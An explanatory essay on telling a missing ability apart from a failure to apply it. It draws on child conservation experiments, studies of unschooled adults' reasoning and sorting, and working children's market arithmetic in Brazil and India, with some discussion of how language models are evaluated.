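# Failure on unfamiliar task formats: missing ability or failure to transfer it

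## What is the difference between lacking an ability and failing to use it?

Psychologists, teachers and AI developers infer abilities from answers. Someone who fails an arithmetic test may be unable to add, or may add without trouble at a market stall and fail the test only because it poses the problem in an unfamiliar way. Researchers have argued for decades about how to tell these cases apart, first in young children and adults with little schooling, and more recently in language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next.

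The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied whether children "conserve" number, meaning they understand that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In his task, the experimenter lays out two equal rows of counters, each counter opposite its partner, and asks whether the rows have the same number. Five-year-olds and eight-year-olds usually agree that they do. The experimenter then spreads one row out and asks again, and the younger children now say that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded from this failure that young children lack a concept of number, as Gelman recounts in *Cognitive Development* (1978).

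James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson (1974) kept the rows and the question but changed who moved the counters. In one version the experimenter spread the row deliberately, as Piaget had. In the other a "naughty" toy bear disarranged it, as if by accident. Vaia's *McGarrigle and Donaldson Naughty Teddy* describes the sample as 80 Edinburgh children aged about four to six, who each took both versions. Thirteen of them (16%) answered correctly when the experimenter moved the counters, and 50 (about 62%) when the bear did. At least 37 children must therefore have been right with the bear and wrong with the experimenter. The video journal JoVE repeated the comparison with only 20 children and found much the same gap, 12% correct against 62%.

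McGarrigle and Donaldson argued that children attend to what an adult does as well as what the adult says. When an adult carefully stretches a row and then asks about it, the question seems to be about the stretching, so the child answers about length. The bear removes that hint. A 1984 study by Samuel and Bryant, cited in Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)*, is consistent with this. It found that children also do better when the experimenter asks the question once instead of twice. A repeated question may sound to a child like a request for a different answer.

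However, Moore, whose criticism is described in Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)*, suggested that the bear distracted the children and that they never noticed the change in the row. A child who missed the change would repeat "the same" and be right by accident. Experimenters can check for this by having the bear take a counter away. A child who is following events should then say that the rows differ. They can also ask children for their reasons, as some later experimenters did, according to Cara's (1990) review of replications in *Modeling the child's development of cardinality*. Without such checks, the 62% is best read as an upper estimate of how many children understood. Even with the bear, 30 of the 80 children failed, so the experimenter's manner can't be the only difficulty.

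### The basic terms

Competence is the underlying capacity or knowledge that a tester wants to detect, here the understanding that spreading counters out doesn't change their number. Performance is what a person or system does under the conditions of a given occasion. The 13 and the 50 are both counts of performance, not of children who have the competence.

Task format means how a tester presents a problem and takes the answer (the wording, materials, setting and type of response), not what the test-taker must work out. McGarrigle and Donaldson meant to change only the format. Moore in effect objects that they also changed the problem, because a child who isn't watching has nothing left to work out.

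An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires that is not part of the ability being tested, such as guessing why an adult has asked the same thing twice. The label is easy to misuse, since anyone can blame a bad result on some side difficulty. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) therefore require that the demand actually lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability. Their example is Hu and Frank's study of whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. Models often do better when probabilities are compared. The direct question adds an auxiliary demand because judging a sentence is a separate skill from tracking its grammar.

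Transfer is applying something learned in one setting or format to another. From early on, Piaget's theory included the idea that transfer can be slow, so children may use an ability in some tasks before others. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, note that by Piaget's own account children do not conserve number before six or seven, mass before eight or weight before ten, although the principle looks the same to an adult in all three cases. They add that no one seriously doubts that preschool children fail the standard tasks, since many researchers have repeated the result, but there is disagreement about what the failure means.

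### From grammar to machines

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as the use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker, because other factors also influence how real people speak. The psychologist Firestone (2020) gives everyday examples in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because their working memory runs out, even though they know how each clause works. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

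Developmental psychologists borrowed the idea to redesign their experiments. Babies drop their toys, which might mean that they don't expect things to fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. So experimenters showed infants scenes in which an object either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, and timed how long they looked. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. That is a generous interpretation of longer looking, but the result at least doesn't depend on how well infants control their hands.

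The same method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but this may be only because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. His failure to learn it even when he didn't have to speak strengthened the case that the competence was missing.

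Firestone proposed treating machines as psychologists treat infants and chimpanzees. Some of an image-recognition system's odd errors, such as taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough, may come from constraints on the system, though observers tend to infer that it doesn't see anything the way people do. Such a system often has to pick its answer from a fixed list of labels, and it receives images in a different form from the human eye. The word "knowledge" is contested when applied to machines, and Millière and Rathkopf leave it out of their definitions. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The distinction is now commonly taught, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) cover it in a section of the textbook *Agentic Large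 Language Models*.

The distinction depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions." A tester can fairly give an examinee a quiet room but not a sheet of answers, and many kinds of help fall between the two. Someone has to decide when the help stops removing obstacles and starts supplying the ability.

### Five causes of a failure

Suppose a five-year-old mistakenly says that the longer of two rows has more counters. The simplest explanation is Piaget's, that the child lacks the ability. On this account, the child has no idea of number separate from how the row looks, so rewording the question would not help.

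A second possibility is that the child misunderstood the task. Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, tested this with another task that young children famously fail. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a green cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a blue one. Asked where Maxi will look for it, three-year-olds generally choose the blue cupboard, where the chocolate really is. Baratgin and colleagues suspected that the children took the adult for a teacher who was checking whether they had followed the story. They gave the task to 62 three-year-olds, some questioned by a human adult and others by a small robot, which was introduced as ignorant and slow, with the child as its mentor. Significantly more children succeeded with the robot. The story and the question were the same for both groups, but the questioner and the child's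 role changed together, so it is hard to say which of the two mattered.

Researchers usually guard against misunderstanding with a comprehension check, a separate test of whether the test-taker has understood the task. In the Maxi task, the experimenter also asks where the chocolate really is, or where Maxi first put it. Correct answers show that a child has followed the story, but the child may still have misunderstood what the experimenter meant by the main question.

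A child may also have the ability but not see that it is relevant. Cara describes children who watch water go from a wide glass into a narrow one and say that there is now more to drink. On Cara's account, they can already represent the amount as unchanged, but they treat that fact as irrelevant and judge by the height of the water, which has worked well for them before. Later, children waver, and may say that the amount is the same after one pouring but deny it after the next. This fits a child who has the idea but is unsure where it applies, but it would also fit a child who is still acquiring the idea, so the behaviour alone does not establish Cara's theory.

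In other cases the child applies the ability, but another demand blocks it. Longer rows usually contain more things, and a habit of judging number by length can override the right answer. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* describes an experiment on whether even adults have to suppress this habit. Something similar happens in artificial networks. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a general method, but answers memorised earlier in training kept interfering with its results on new problems until further training removed them.

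Finally, the fault may lie in the scoring. A good answer can differ from the canonical response, which is the answer the test's designers count as correct. Some young children count "one, three, four, six", always in that order. A tester who wants the standard number words will mark this wrong. *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, 2018) reports Gelman and Gallistel's argument that such private lists are a sign that the child grasps a principle of counting, that the words must keep a fixed order. Whether the child's answer is an error therefore depends on whether the test is meant to measure vocabulary or counting.

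### Why a single score cannot settle the matter

All five causes can produce the same wrong answer, and several may be at work in a group of children. A success rate of 16% could mean that 16% of the children had the concept and all of them showed it, or that 80% had it and only a fifth of those showed it. A tester can't tell which from the score alone, and has to change something, such as the questioner or the materials, to see whether the score changes. Even then the result needs interpreting, as Moore's objection to the bear shows.

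A tester can miss an ability that exists or credit one that doesn't. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a nervous student who knows the subject but fails the exam, and a student who passes by cheating. Like the cheating student, a language model that had stored an enormous table of sums would look competent, but only until someone asked for a sum outside the table.

Guarding against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. An easier or friendlier format lets children show an ability that the standard task misses, but it may also let some pass who have understood nothing. A stricter format has the opposite effect. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about undeserved success and treat failure as proof that the ability is missing. They suspect that the motive is a reasonable wish to dampen hype. Their complaint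 is fair up to a point, but it does not justify explaining away every failure. Firestone's answer is a set of rules for comparing humans and machines fairly.

An ability may also be partial, rather than simply present or absent. Cara argues from three experiments that children apply the same grasp of number first to single sets, then to comparisons between sets, and later to Piaget's full task. If so, the children who succeeded with the bear had a real but narrower ability, and Piaget and the Edinburgh researchers were measuring different stages of the same development.

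In a school, what to teach depends on the diagnosis. A child who has no concept of number needs work on number, while a child who misreads the teacher's questions would gain little from that work and might need only a differently worded exercise. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Michael Cole and Jerome Bruner warned that testing people from different backgrounds can lead researchers to mistake whole populations' unfamiliarity with tests for a mental defect. With AI systems, underestimating and overestimating ability can both be dangerous. Developers who take a failed test as proof that a model cannot do something harmful may release it without safeguards, and a hospital that trusts a high score may find that the system fails on cases presented slightly differently. The source of a failure may also be unclear. In many current systems, a surrounding program, which van Duijn and colleagues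 call the harness, writes the language model's prompts and processes its answers. If the harness garbles a correct answer, the system fails the test even though the model solved the problem.

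## What do unschooled adults' failures on logic and sorting tests show?

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school and could not read. He gave them syllogisms, logic problems in which two statements, the premises, together settle the answer to a question. In the best-known one, villagers were told that all bears are white in the snowy Far North and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there were. One villager replied, "I don't know what color the bears there are, I never saw them."

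Few of the villagers without schooling reasoned from the premises. Some declined to answer, as this one did, and others guessed or relied on what they already knew. They had the most trouble when the premises described things outside their experience. When Luria asked people to repeat the problems, they often left out the words that linked the premises, which left two unconnected statements. But villagers who had helped to plan work on the new collective farms accepted such problems and reasoned from the premises. Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had changed how people thought as well as what they knew.

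The bear answer is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the villager reasons validly, though not from the premises Luria supplied. The villager argues that people can't vouch for what they haven't seen, and that someone who hasn't seen these bears therefore can't say what colour they are.

### Reasoning from experience

The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner developed this point in the 1970s in Liberia, where she worked with the Kpelle, who live mainly by growing rice. She recorded the reasons people gave as well as their answers. In one interview a farmer heard that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that a Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. Asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, the farmer said he couldn't answer because he had never met him. When the interviewer pressed him, he explained that if you know a person you can answer questions about him, and if you don't, it is hard.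 In that explanation he applied a general rule to a particular case, which he had declined to do with the rule in the problem.

Scribner called this habit an empirical bias. She proposed that schooling shifts people towards a more "theoretical" approach, as Burnett and Medin, in *Reasoning Across Cultures*, recount, so that they become willing to reason from premises they have no other grounds to believe. On this view a logic problem is a special kind of talk with its own rules, which pupils learn to recognise. (Scribner and Cole later tried to separate the effects of school from those of reading, among the Vai of Liberia.)

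*Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) reports that unschooled adults in Kpelle country answered only 33% of the verbal logic problems correctly, and mostly for the wrong reasons. Young adults in high school answered 90% correctly. Children who had reached third grade answered more like the high-school students, while children who had never attended school answered like the unschooled adults.

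People can also reach a right answer from experience rather than from the premises. One problem stated that some *kwi* (Western) people are wealthy and that all wealthy people are powerful, and asked whether some *kwi* people are powerful. One person correctly said yes, but left out the premise about all wealthy people when repeating the problem. This person could have answered without it, because anyone in Liberia knew that *kwi* people were both rich and powerful.

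Scribner's account doesn't explain every wrong answer. In a further study she had people answer a problem, repeat it from memory, hear it again slowly and repeat it at once. The second repetition was often no more complete than the first. In one problem, a chief's brother gives the chief either a goat or a chicken, and he doesn't give a goat. One person said yes, he gave the chicken, and gave as the only reason "I know he gave it to him." This person left out of both repetitions that the brother had not given a goat. Cole and Scribner treat such answers as essentially arbitrary. Here people had lost part of the problem before they could reason from it, which is closer to misunderstanding the task than to preferring their own premises.

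Putting the problems in a story made them easier to remember. John Gay, who studied the Kpelle with Michael Cole, told people about two suitors who threaten to kill a father unless he accepts one of them. One suitor insists that the father take "money and sickness", the other "money or sickness", so the father has to understand the difference between "and" and "or" to choose well. Gay tried versions with good and bad gifts on two unschooled Kpelle groups, a group of Kpelle high-school students and 36 American college students. All four groups gave the same percentage of wrong answers, but the Americans gave more right ones because about a fifth of the replies in each Kpelle group fell outside the options. When both gifts were bad, for example, some people said they would rather die than accept either suitor. If such replies count as errors, the Americans and Kpelle differ in logic; if they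 are set aside, the groups differ in willingness to accept the terms of the story. Under either scoring, the Kpelle with schooling did no better than those without.

Scribner (1976), in *Situating the Experiment in Cross-Cultural Research*, pointed out that outside the tests, people in such communities reason elegantly when they settle disputes or bargain over the terms for taking part in a Western research project. This makes a general inability to reason implausible, but it doesn't show that the same people can reason from a stranger's unsupported premises, as the syllogisms required.

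### Premises from another planet

If Scribner was right, people who resist a premise should accept it once they have a reason to set their own experience aside. Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005), in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, tested this with two groups of Brazilian adults, one illiterate and unschooled, the other with limited schooling. Some problems contained a premise about something unknown to the participants, and others contained a premise that contradicted their everyday experience. In one condition the experimenters gave only a minimal prompt, and in the other they explicitly told people to think of the premises as being about a distant planet.

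With the minimal prompt, both groups showed the usual empirical bias. With the planet prompt, both reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions by referring to the premises. The justifications matter because a cooperative listener could answer a problem like Luria's correctly just by naming the only colour mentioned.

The planet prompt showed people how to treat the premises, which Luria's interviewers had left them to work out. It contained no lesson in logic and no clue to the answers, so an adult who lacked the ability to draw the conclusion would have gained nothing from hearing that the bears lived on another planet. The result is therefore strong evidence that these adults could already reason deductively, at least on short problems.

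In the experiment, adults with limited schooling showed the same bias as those with none, which makes the effect of schooling less clear. Among the Kpelle children, a few years of school seemed to be enough to change the answers. The effect may depend on the type of school or wear off after people leave, but the experiment wasn't designed to test either possibility.

The idea for the prompt came from research with children. In a companion study, *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005) gave syllogisms to middle-class five-year-olds in England and Brazil who attended school, and to poor five-year-olds in Brazil who never had. Presenting the problems as make-believe eliminated the difference between the schooled and unschooled children.

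### Sorting the same cards again

A second kind of test asks people to sort things into groups. In *The New Mathematics and an Old Culture* (1967), Gay and Cole describe their work in Liberia, where they had gone to find out why Kpelle children struggled with school mathematics, which often begins with sets of objects. They laid out eight cards, each showing two or five triangles or squares in red or green, so a person could sort them into two piles by shape, colour or number. At first nearly everyone, including schoolchildren, found this almost impossible. People shuffled the cards for a while and then looked up expectantly.

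Gay and Cole suspected that the instructions were unclear and the figures too strange, so they changed both. Before the test, the experimenter demonstrated all three ways of sorting with a different pack. Gay and Cole also made a new set of cards, replacing the triangles and squares with a woman beating rice with a baby on her back, and a man carrying a bucket of water with a dog behind him. The demonstration increased the number of sorts people made, but the familiar pictures made no significant difference.

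Even with the demonstration, the unschooled adults rarely found all three arrangements. Of 63 adults, 95% sorted the cards once, 65% made a second sort and 16% a third. Schoolchildren did somewhat better, with 72% making a second sort and 36% a third. The adults averaged about a minute on their first sort. Gay and Cole remark that a typical American twelve-year-old sees all three arrangements at a glance.

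They were nonetheless "certain" that the same people would have had no trouble sorting cotton goods by whether the cloth was local or shop-bought, sewn or unsewn, dirty or clean. They didn't test this, but Irwin and McLaughlin (1970) tried something similar with the Mano, another Liberian people, using eight bowls of rice that differed in bowl size, type of rice and whether the rice was polished. Mano farmers were worse than schoolchildren at finding a second way to sort cards with triangles and squares. But Cole and Scribner report that the farmers re-sorted the rice about as well as the schoolchildren re-sorted the cards. Unlike the shapes on the cards, however, the rice was both familiar and a real object.

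The drawings may have been the larger obstacle. Deregowski and Serpell (1971) gave third-grade pupils in Aberdeen, Scotland, and Lusaka, Zambia, either toy animals and vehicles or photographs of the same toys. The Scottish children were clearly better at sorting the photographs into groups and subgroups without prompting, but the two groups sorted the toys equally well. If flat images were difficult in themselves, that would explain why it didn't help when Gay and Cole used a card showing a woman beating rice.

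Familiar materials don't always help. Zinacantecos in southern Mexico sorted and re-sorted flowers no better than unfamiliar rods. They sometimes did worse with the flowers when they had to group them by colour, which isn't how they put bouquets together. Knowing what flowers are for may make it harder to treat them as a set of coloured objects.

Another explanation is that people thought they had finished. Sharp and Cole gave a similar card test in rural Yucatán, Mexico. Only 8% of teenagers with a year of schooling or less found a second way to sort the cards, compared with 60% of sixth-graders, most of whom were younger. Cole and Scribner suggest that school may teach people that a set of objects has no single correct arrangement. Someone who thinks they have found the only correct arrangement has little reason to look for another. This explanation seems less likely for the Kpelle, though,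 because the experimenter had just shown them three ways of sorting a pack of cards and asked for three more.

In an often-told story, Joseph Glick, who worked with Cole and Gay, described a Kpelle farmer who grouped objects by how people use them, putting a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange. The farmer said a wise man would do it that way. The exasperated experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, and the farmer put the foods in one pile and the tools in another, as the experimenter had wanted all along. The story illustrates how a person can know the expected arrangement and think it stupid, but it is only an anecdote. Glick did not report how many farmers were asked or how many would have done the same.

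In a more systematic study, *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, Scribner (1974) asked Kpelle adults to group 25 common objects, including foods, clothes, cooking utensils and hunting gear. Unschooled people who lived near a road or worked for wages mostly grouped the objects by category, as high-school students did. Farmers from a remote village did so much less, and 70% of the people there gave reasons that had nothing to do with the objects, such as "I like them this way". But people in every group later used their own groupings to order what they remembered, which suggests that the groupings weren't haphazard, even when people couldn't or wouldn't explain them.

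### The strange box and the matchboxes

The best-controlled of the Kpelle studies, reported by Cole, Gay and colleagues in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (1971), used a metal box from American psychologists' studies of inference in children. The box had three panels. Pressing a button on one side panel released a marble, and pressing a button on the other released a ball bearing. Dropping the correct object into a hole in the middle panel released a charm. People learned each step separately, with the other panels closed. Then the experimenter opened all three panels to see whether they would combine the steps by getting the correct object and using it straight away.

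Three of the 20 unschooled young adults (15%) did this directly, compared with only 30% of students of about the same age. In earlier research, about half of American third-graders had solved the problem directly. Many people pressed both side buttons at once and got both objects, so some of those who eventually won the charm may have chosen between them by luck. Some unschooled participants seemed frightened, and others sat and waited for instructions. Cole and colleagues called their experiment a model of how not to do cross-cultural research, because they couldn't tell whether people had trouble with the inference, the instructions or the machine.

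They then rebuilt the problem with familiar objects. They replaced the side panels with two matchboxes, one wrapped in tape, and put a key of a different colour in each. One key opened a small locked box with a sweet inside. As before, people learned which matchbox held which key, and separately which key fitted the lock. This time 80% of the unschooled adults went directly to the right matchbox and opened the lock.

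Cole and colleagues recognized that their new version may have given people half of the solution, since everyone already knew that keys open locks. To check, they ran seven variations that mixed familiar and unfamiliar parts, each with 20 Kpelle schoolchildren aged 10 to 14. The children did better when the problem began with something familiar. When it began with the unfamiliar machine, ending with a lock made little difference, except that they responded a little faster, which suggests that knowing about locks was not the main reason for the improvement. American first-graders also did better when they began with matchboxes, so their poor scores on the original box may have had more to do with the machine than with inference.

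These variations involved schoolchildren, so the evidence against the lock explanation is indirect for unschooled adults. The two adult groups were also different people, and the second may have been older. Still, the rise from 15% to 80% is large, and the adults who used the matchboxes had to combine separately learned steps just as the others did.

### When each group wins on its own ground

All the tests so far came from the schooled world, and schooled people usually did better on them. Gay and Cole also tried a test from Kpelle life. They asked 20 unschooled Kpelle adults to estimate how many cups of rice were in each of four containers, which held between one and a half and six cups. The Kpelle adults were extremely accurate. Eighty American adults with little education did poorly, especially with the larger amounts.

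Cole and Bruner, in *Cultural Differences and Inferences About Psychological Processes*, later described the Americans in this comparison as Yale sophomores. But according to the original account, Yale students took a different test, in which people had about ten seconds to estimate the number of stones in piles of 10 to 100. The Kpelle adults, who often used stones as counters, were more accurate than both the Yale students and a group of poorly educated Americans. After the experimenter told the students that one of the piles contained 60 stones, their estimates immediately became as accurate as those of the Kpelle. The students could judge quantities but had lacked a reference point. Gay and Cole thought of the hint only after they had tested the Kpelle, so nobody knows whether it would have improved their estimates too.

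The Americans were better at estimating distances across a room in hand-spans, but the groups differed little when they used arm-spans, the unit the Kpelle use to measure cloth. Gay and Cole attribute the Kpelle adults' skill at estimating rice to a lifetime of buying and selling it by the cup. This is plausible but incomplete, because American schoolchildren estimated the rice about as accurately as Kpelle schoolchildren, who did nearly as well as the Kpelle adults.

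Rice and floor distances are different problems, and so are stones and hand-spans. In a study published in 1979, the psychologist Robert Serpell kept the problem the same and changed only the material. Zambian and English children copied patterns by bending wire, drawing with a pencil or shaping clay. The Zambian children, who commonly made toy cars out of wire, did better than the English children with wire. The English children did better with pencil and paper, and the two groups did about equally well with clay.

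The group that did better changed with the test format, which is known as a crossed result, or crossover. Every version required the children to see the pattern, so a difference in perceiving patterns can't by itself explain the change. Nor can shyness with a strange adult or a general dislike of tests, since either should have lowered a group's scores in all three materials. The crossover shows that each group had skills specific to a material, which a single score would have mixed up with the perception of patterns. A psychologist who had given only the drawing test could have concluded that Zambian children were worse at perceiving patterns, and one who had given only the wire test could have concluded the opposite. The crossover doesn't prove that the groups were equally good at perceiving patterns, because the clay might have been too crude to reveal a small difference.

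### Which failures gave way

People improved most clearly when experimenters set problems on a distant planet or used matchboxes. The reasoning required stayed the same, but most people then succeeded. A new setting wouldn't give someone the ability to combine two pieces of information, so the simplest explanation is that people already had the ability and did not apply it in the original format.

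Failures at sorting cards were harder to remove. A demonstration helped, but over a third of the adults still never found a second way to sort the cards, and using familiar pictures didn't improve the results further. These adults may never have needed to learn to re-sort things. But a change that doesn't help is weaker evidence than one that does, because the experimenter may have removed the wrong obstacle. The Mano farmers' success with bowls of rice suggests that Gay and Cole should have replaced the cards rather than changed the pictures on them. Settling the question would require testing the same people with familiar and unfamiliar things, each as both objects and pictures.

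The crossed results are evidence against ranking whole groups by general ability. They don't show that everyone has the same abilities, and Cole and Bruner warn that this conclusion is often as unwarranted as the claim that poor scores prove a deficit. A person may have an ability but be able to use it in fewer situations than someone else, which can matter a great deal if jobs and schooling require it in situations where that person can't use it.

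Cole and colleagues start from the more generous assumption that people have the skills their daily lives require. When an experiment fails to reveal one of these skills, they usually suspect the experiment. They would also question fieldworkers' reports about daily life, but only after exhausting the alternatives. This assumption guards against judging people incapable because they did poorly with an odd machine, but it needs independent evidence of the skill, and they admit to having little. Rice farming took up much of every Kpelle adult's time and involved many difficult decisions, yet the researchers had almost no data on the thinking it required.

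## Why can children calculate prices at work and fail sums at school?

Market selling is much easier to study than rice farming, because every sale has a right price and anyone can check the seller's arithmetic. In the early 1980s, psychologists in Recife, a city in north-eastern Brazil, began testing children who worked at street stalls.

*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) describes four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15, with between one and eight years of schooling. A researcher went as a customer to the stall where each child worked, asked what various purchases would cost, and asked how the child had worked it out. Within a week, the same researcher gave the child a formal pencil-and-paper test of problems the child had already solved at the stall. Some were bare sums such as 105 + 105. Others were short word problems, such as working out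 what Maria pays for some bananas. The children answered 98% of the questions correctly at the stall, but on the test they got 74% of the word problems and 37% of the bare sums right.

The children's workings show what went wrong. A 12-year-old selling coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each was asked for four. The child said that three would be 105, added 30 and then 5, and got 140. Working out 35 × 4 on paper, the same child correctly multiplied 5 by 4, wrote 0 and carried 2. But the child then added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, instead of after, and wrote 200. A nine-year-old who had counted "40, 80, 120" for three coconuts got 70 for 40 × 3 by adding the 4 and the 3.

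These children could find the price of several coconuts, but they had learned the written procedure badly. They could sometimes reach the right answer without it. One child wrote 130 as the answer to 420 + 80. When the researcher asked how they got this, the child started again out loud, counting up in hundreds, and reached 500.

With only five children, the percentages are rough, and the difference between scores at the stall and on the word problems was not statistically significant. All five children also took the stall test first, though that practice should have helped them on the formal test.

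### Undercover shoppers in India

Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on a much larger scale in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*. They tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 pupils at nearby schools who had never sold anything. Most of the working children also went to school, and nearly all the rest had attended in the past.

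In Kolkata, pairs of researchers posing as shoppers bought unusual quantities of two goods from each of 201 children. If the child got the total wrong, they asked the child to check it. They then paid with a large note and took the change. Other pairs repeated this twice. By the second try, 95% to 98% of the children were right. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, an earlier paper by Banerjee and colleagues on the same children, reports that about 90% were right on the first try.

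The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard Indian arithmetic test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on paper, and 54% could do two-digit subtraction. Asking the questions aloud didn't help. Only 3% of the 117 children asked to divide 413 by 3 got it right.

The results were similar for 400 more working children in Delhi. The researchers also tested 200 schoolchildren there, who sold plastic goods for plastic money in a pretend market in their classroom. Both groups worked out the prices for five imaginary sales and could use pen and paper.

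| Test in Delhi | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Selling two goods (real or pretend market) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Imaginary sales, average of five | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

### Working out a bill

In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, a customer buys 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pays with a 200-rupee note. A pupil using written methods would multiply 20 by 0.8 and 15 by 1.4, add the results and subtract the total from 200.

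A seller can work out the change without writing anything, by starting from whole kilograms. A kilogram of potatoes costs 20 rupees and 200 grams cost 4, so 800 grams cost 16. A kilogram of onions costs 15 and another 400 grams cost 6, so 1.4 kilograms cost 21. The total is 37. Taking 30 from 200 leaves 170, and taking away the other 7 leaves 163 rupees in change.

Banerjee and colleagues call this splitting of numbers decomposition. To multiply 43 by 11, for example, a child can multiply 43 by 10 and add 43. In Delhi, 44% of the sellers they asked said they had priced imaginary sales of their own goods by decomposing or rounding the numbers. Duflo gave The Hechinger Report the example of 490 × 20, which a seller might work out by multiplying 500 by 20 and subtracting 200.

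Sellers also round the price of each item. A child could charge 15 rupees for the potatoes and 20 for the onions, then return 165 from 200 rupees. Indian shopkeepers commonly do this, so in Delhi the researchers accepted rounded prices as correct for both the sellers and the schoolchildren. This is a fair way to test whether a child can run a stall, but it makes a sale easier to get right than a written division, which has only one right answer.

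### Rival explanations

To keep the sellers from relying on memorised prices, the shoppers avoided common quantities such as half a kilogram, and the researchers also asked about goods the children didn't sell. About half the Kolkata children could work out the cost of 300 grams of oil at 100 rupees a kilogram and 800 grams of rice at 80. They can't have memorised that answer, but the success rate was lower than the over 95% for ordinary sales, so memory may have helped with those.

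The five imaginary sales in Delhi became progressively less like the child's own work. Children got 96% right when the item was one they sold that day at its usual price, and 88% when the price was new. Adding a second item lowered this to 69%. The last two questions changed both the goods and the unit, so a child who sold carrots by the kilogram might have to price bananas by the piece. Children got 63% of these right with one item and 61% with two. Pricing a single item took one multiplication whether or not the unit was familiar, so much of the fall from 88% to 63% probably came from the unfamiliar goods and units. Even in market arithmetic, then, the children's skill was partly tied to what they sold.

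Help from others explains little of the children's success at work. In Delhi, 2% of the children had help with a sale, one child used a calculator and nobody wrote anything down. The sellers were not unusually good at school arithmetic either, since their written scores were close to those of other children in the same regions. However, 84 of the 285 children whom the researchers approached in Kolkata left early or declined the tests, and they had made more mistakes in their sales than those who stayed, so the market scores from Kolkata come from the more accurate sellers.

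Child sellers can lose money by getting a price wrong, but a lack of incentive doesn't seem to explain their poor results on written tests. The researchers offered some of the Delhi sellers, chosen at random, 10 rupees for every correct answer, and these children did no better on the written test than those who received only a fixed payment. Offering schoolchildren gifts for correct answers made no clear difference either.

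Another possibility is that the school questions made the sellers nervous. In a later Delhi study, researchers told some sellers that they wanted to know how market children became so good at mental calculation, and told others that market children often do poorly in school. They also varied whether the market problems or the abstract ones came first. Children who heard the encouraging message, began with market problems, or both, reported somewhat less stress, but their subtraction didn't improve. Mild nerves are therefore unlikely to explain the failures. However, the reductions in stress were small, and only one of the three was statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't show how the children would have done if fully at ease.

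The researchers wanted a question that would be familiar to both groups, so they wrote a word problem, which pupils often do at school, about the kind of purchase that sellers handle every day. Vishal takes 200 rupees to a market where peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, and the children have to work out how much money he has left. The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, so the answer is 137. Without pen and paper, 36% of the working children solved this at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

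Hints made little difference to either group. Schoolchildren told to break Vishal's problem into parts and round the numbers did no better than those who just tried again. Encouraging sellers to think of an abstract problem in a concrete setting lowered their scores by 2 percentage points, and a hint about rounding raised them by 1, but both differences could easily be due to chance. If the sellers had only needed a reminder that they already knew how to do such sums, the hints should have helped more.

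### With the same numbers

The most striking comparison, between nearly perfect sales and 15% on written division, involves several differences at once. The sellers worked with their own goods and could round their prices, while the test required an exact answer in an unfamiliar setting and a different operation. A seller multiplies a price by a weight and subtracts to find the change, but rarely needs a division like 413 by 3. About 60% of the Kolkata children who heard that question didn't attempt it. When the researchers asked how many 3-rupee items someone could buy with 24 rupees, 85% answered correctly. But this problem has smaller numbers and no remainder, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell from it how much the mention of money helped.

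In the later Delhi study, the researchers made a fairer comparison. They asked children addition and multiplication questions aloud, and randomly assigned each child to hear the same numbers either in concrete problems or as bare sums. The working children got 72% of the concrete problems right and 64% of the bare sums. Schoolchildren did better on the bare sums, getting 78% right, compared with 73% of the concrete problems.

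So the setting affects the two groups in opposite directions, but its effect is about a tenth of the 80-point gap between sales and written division. This comparison included no subtraction or division, where the effect might be larger, but the hint to think of a concrete setting didn't help sellers with subtraction problems. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than whether a question mentions vegetables.

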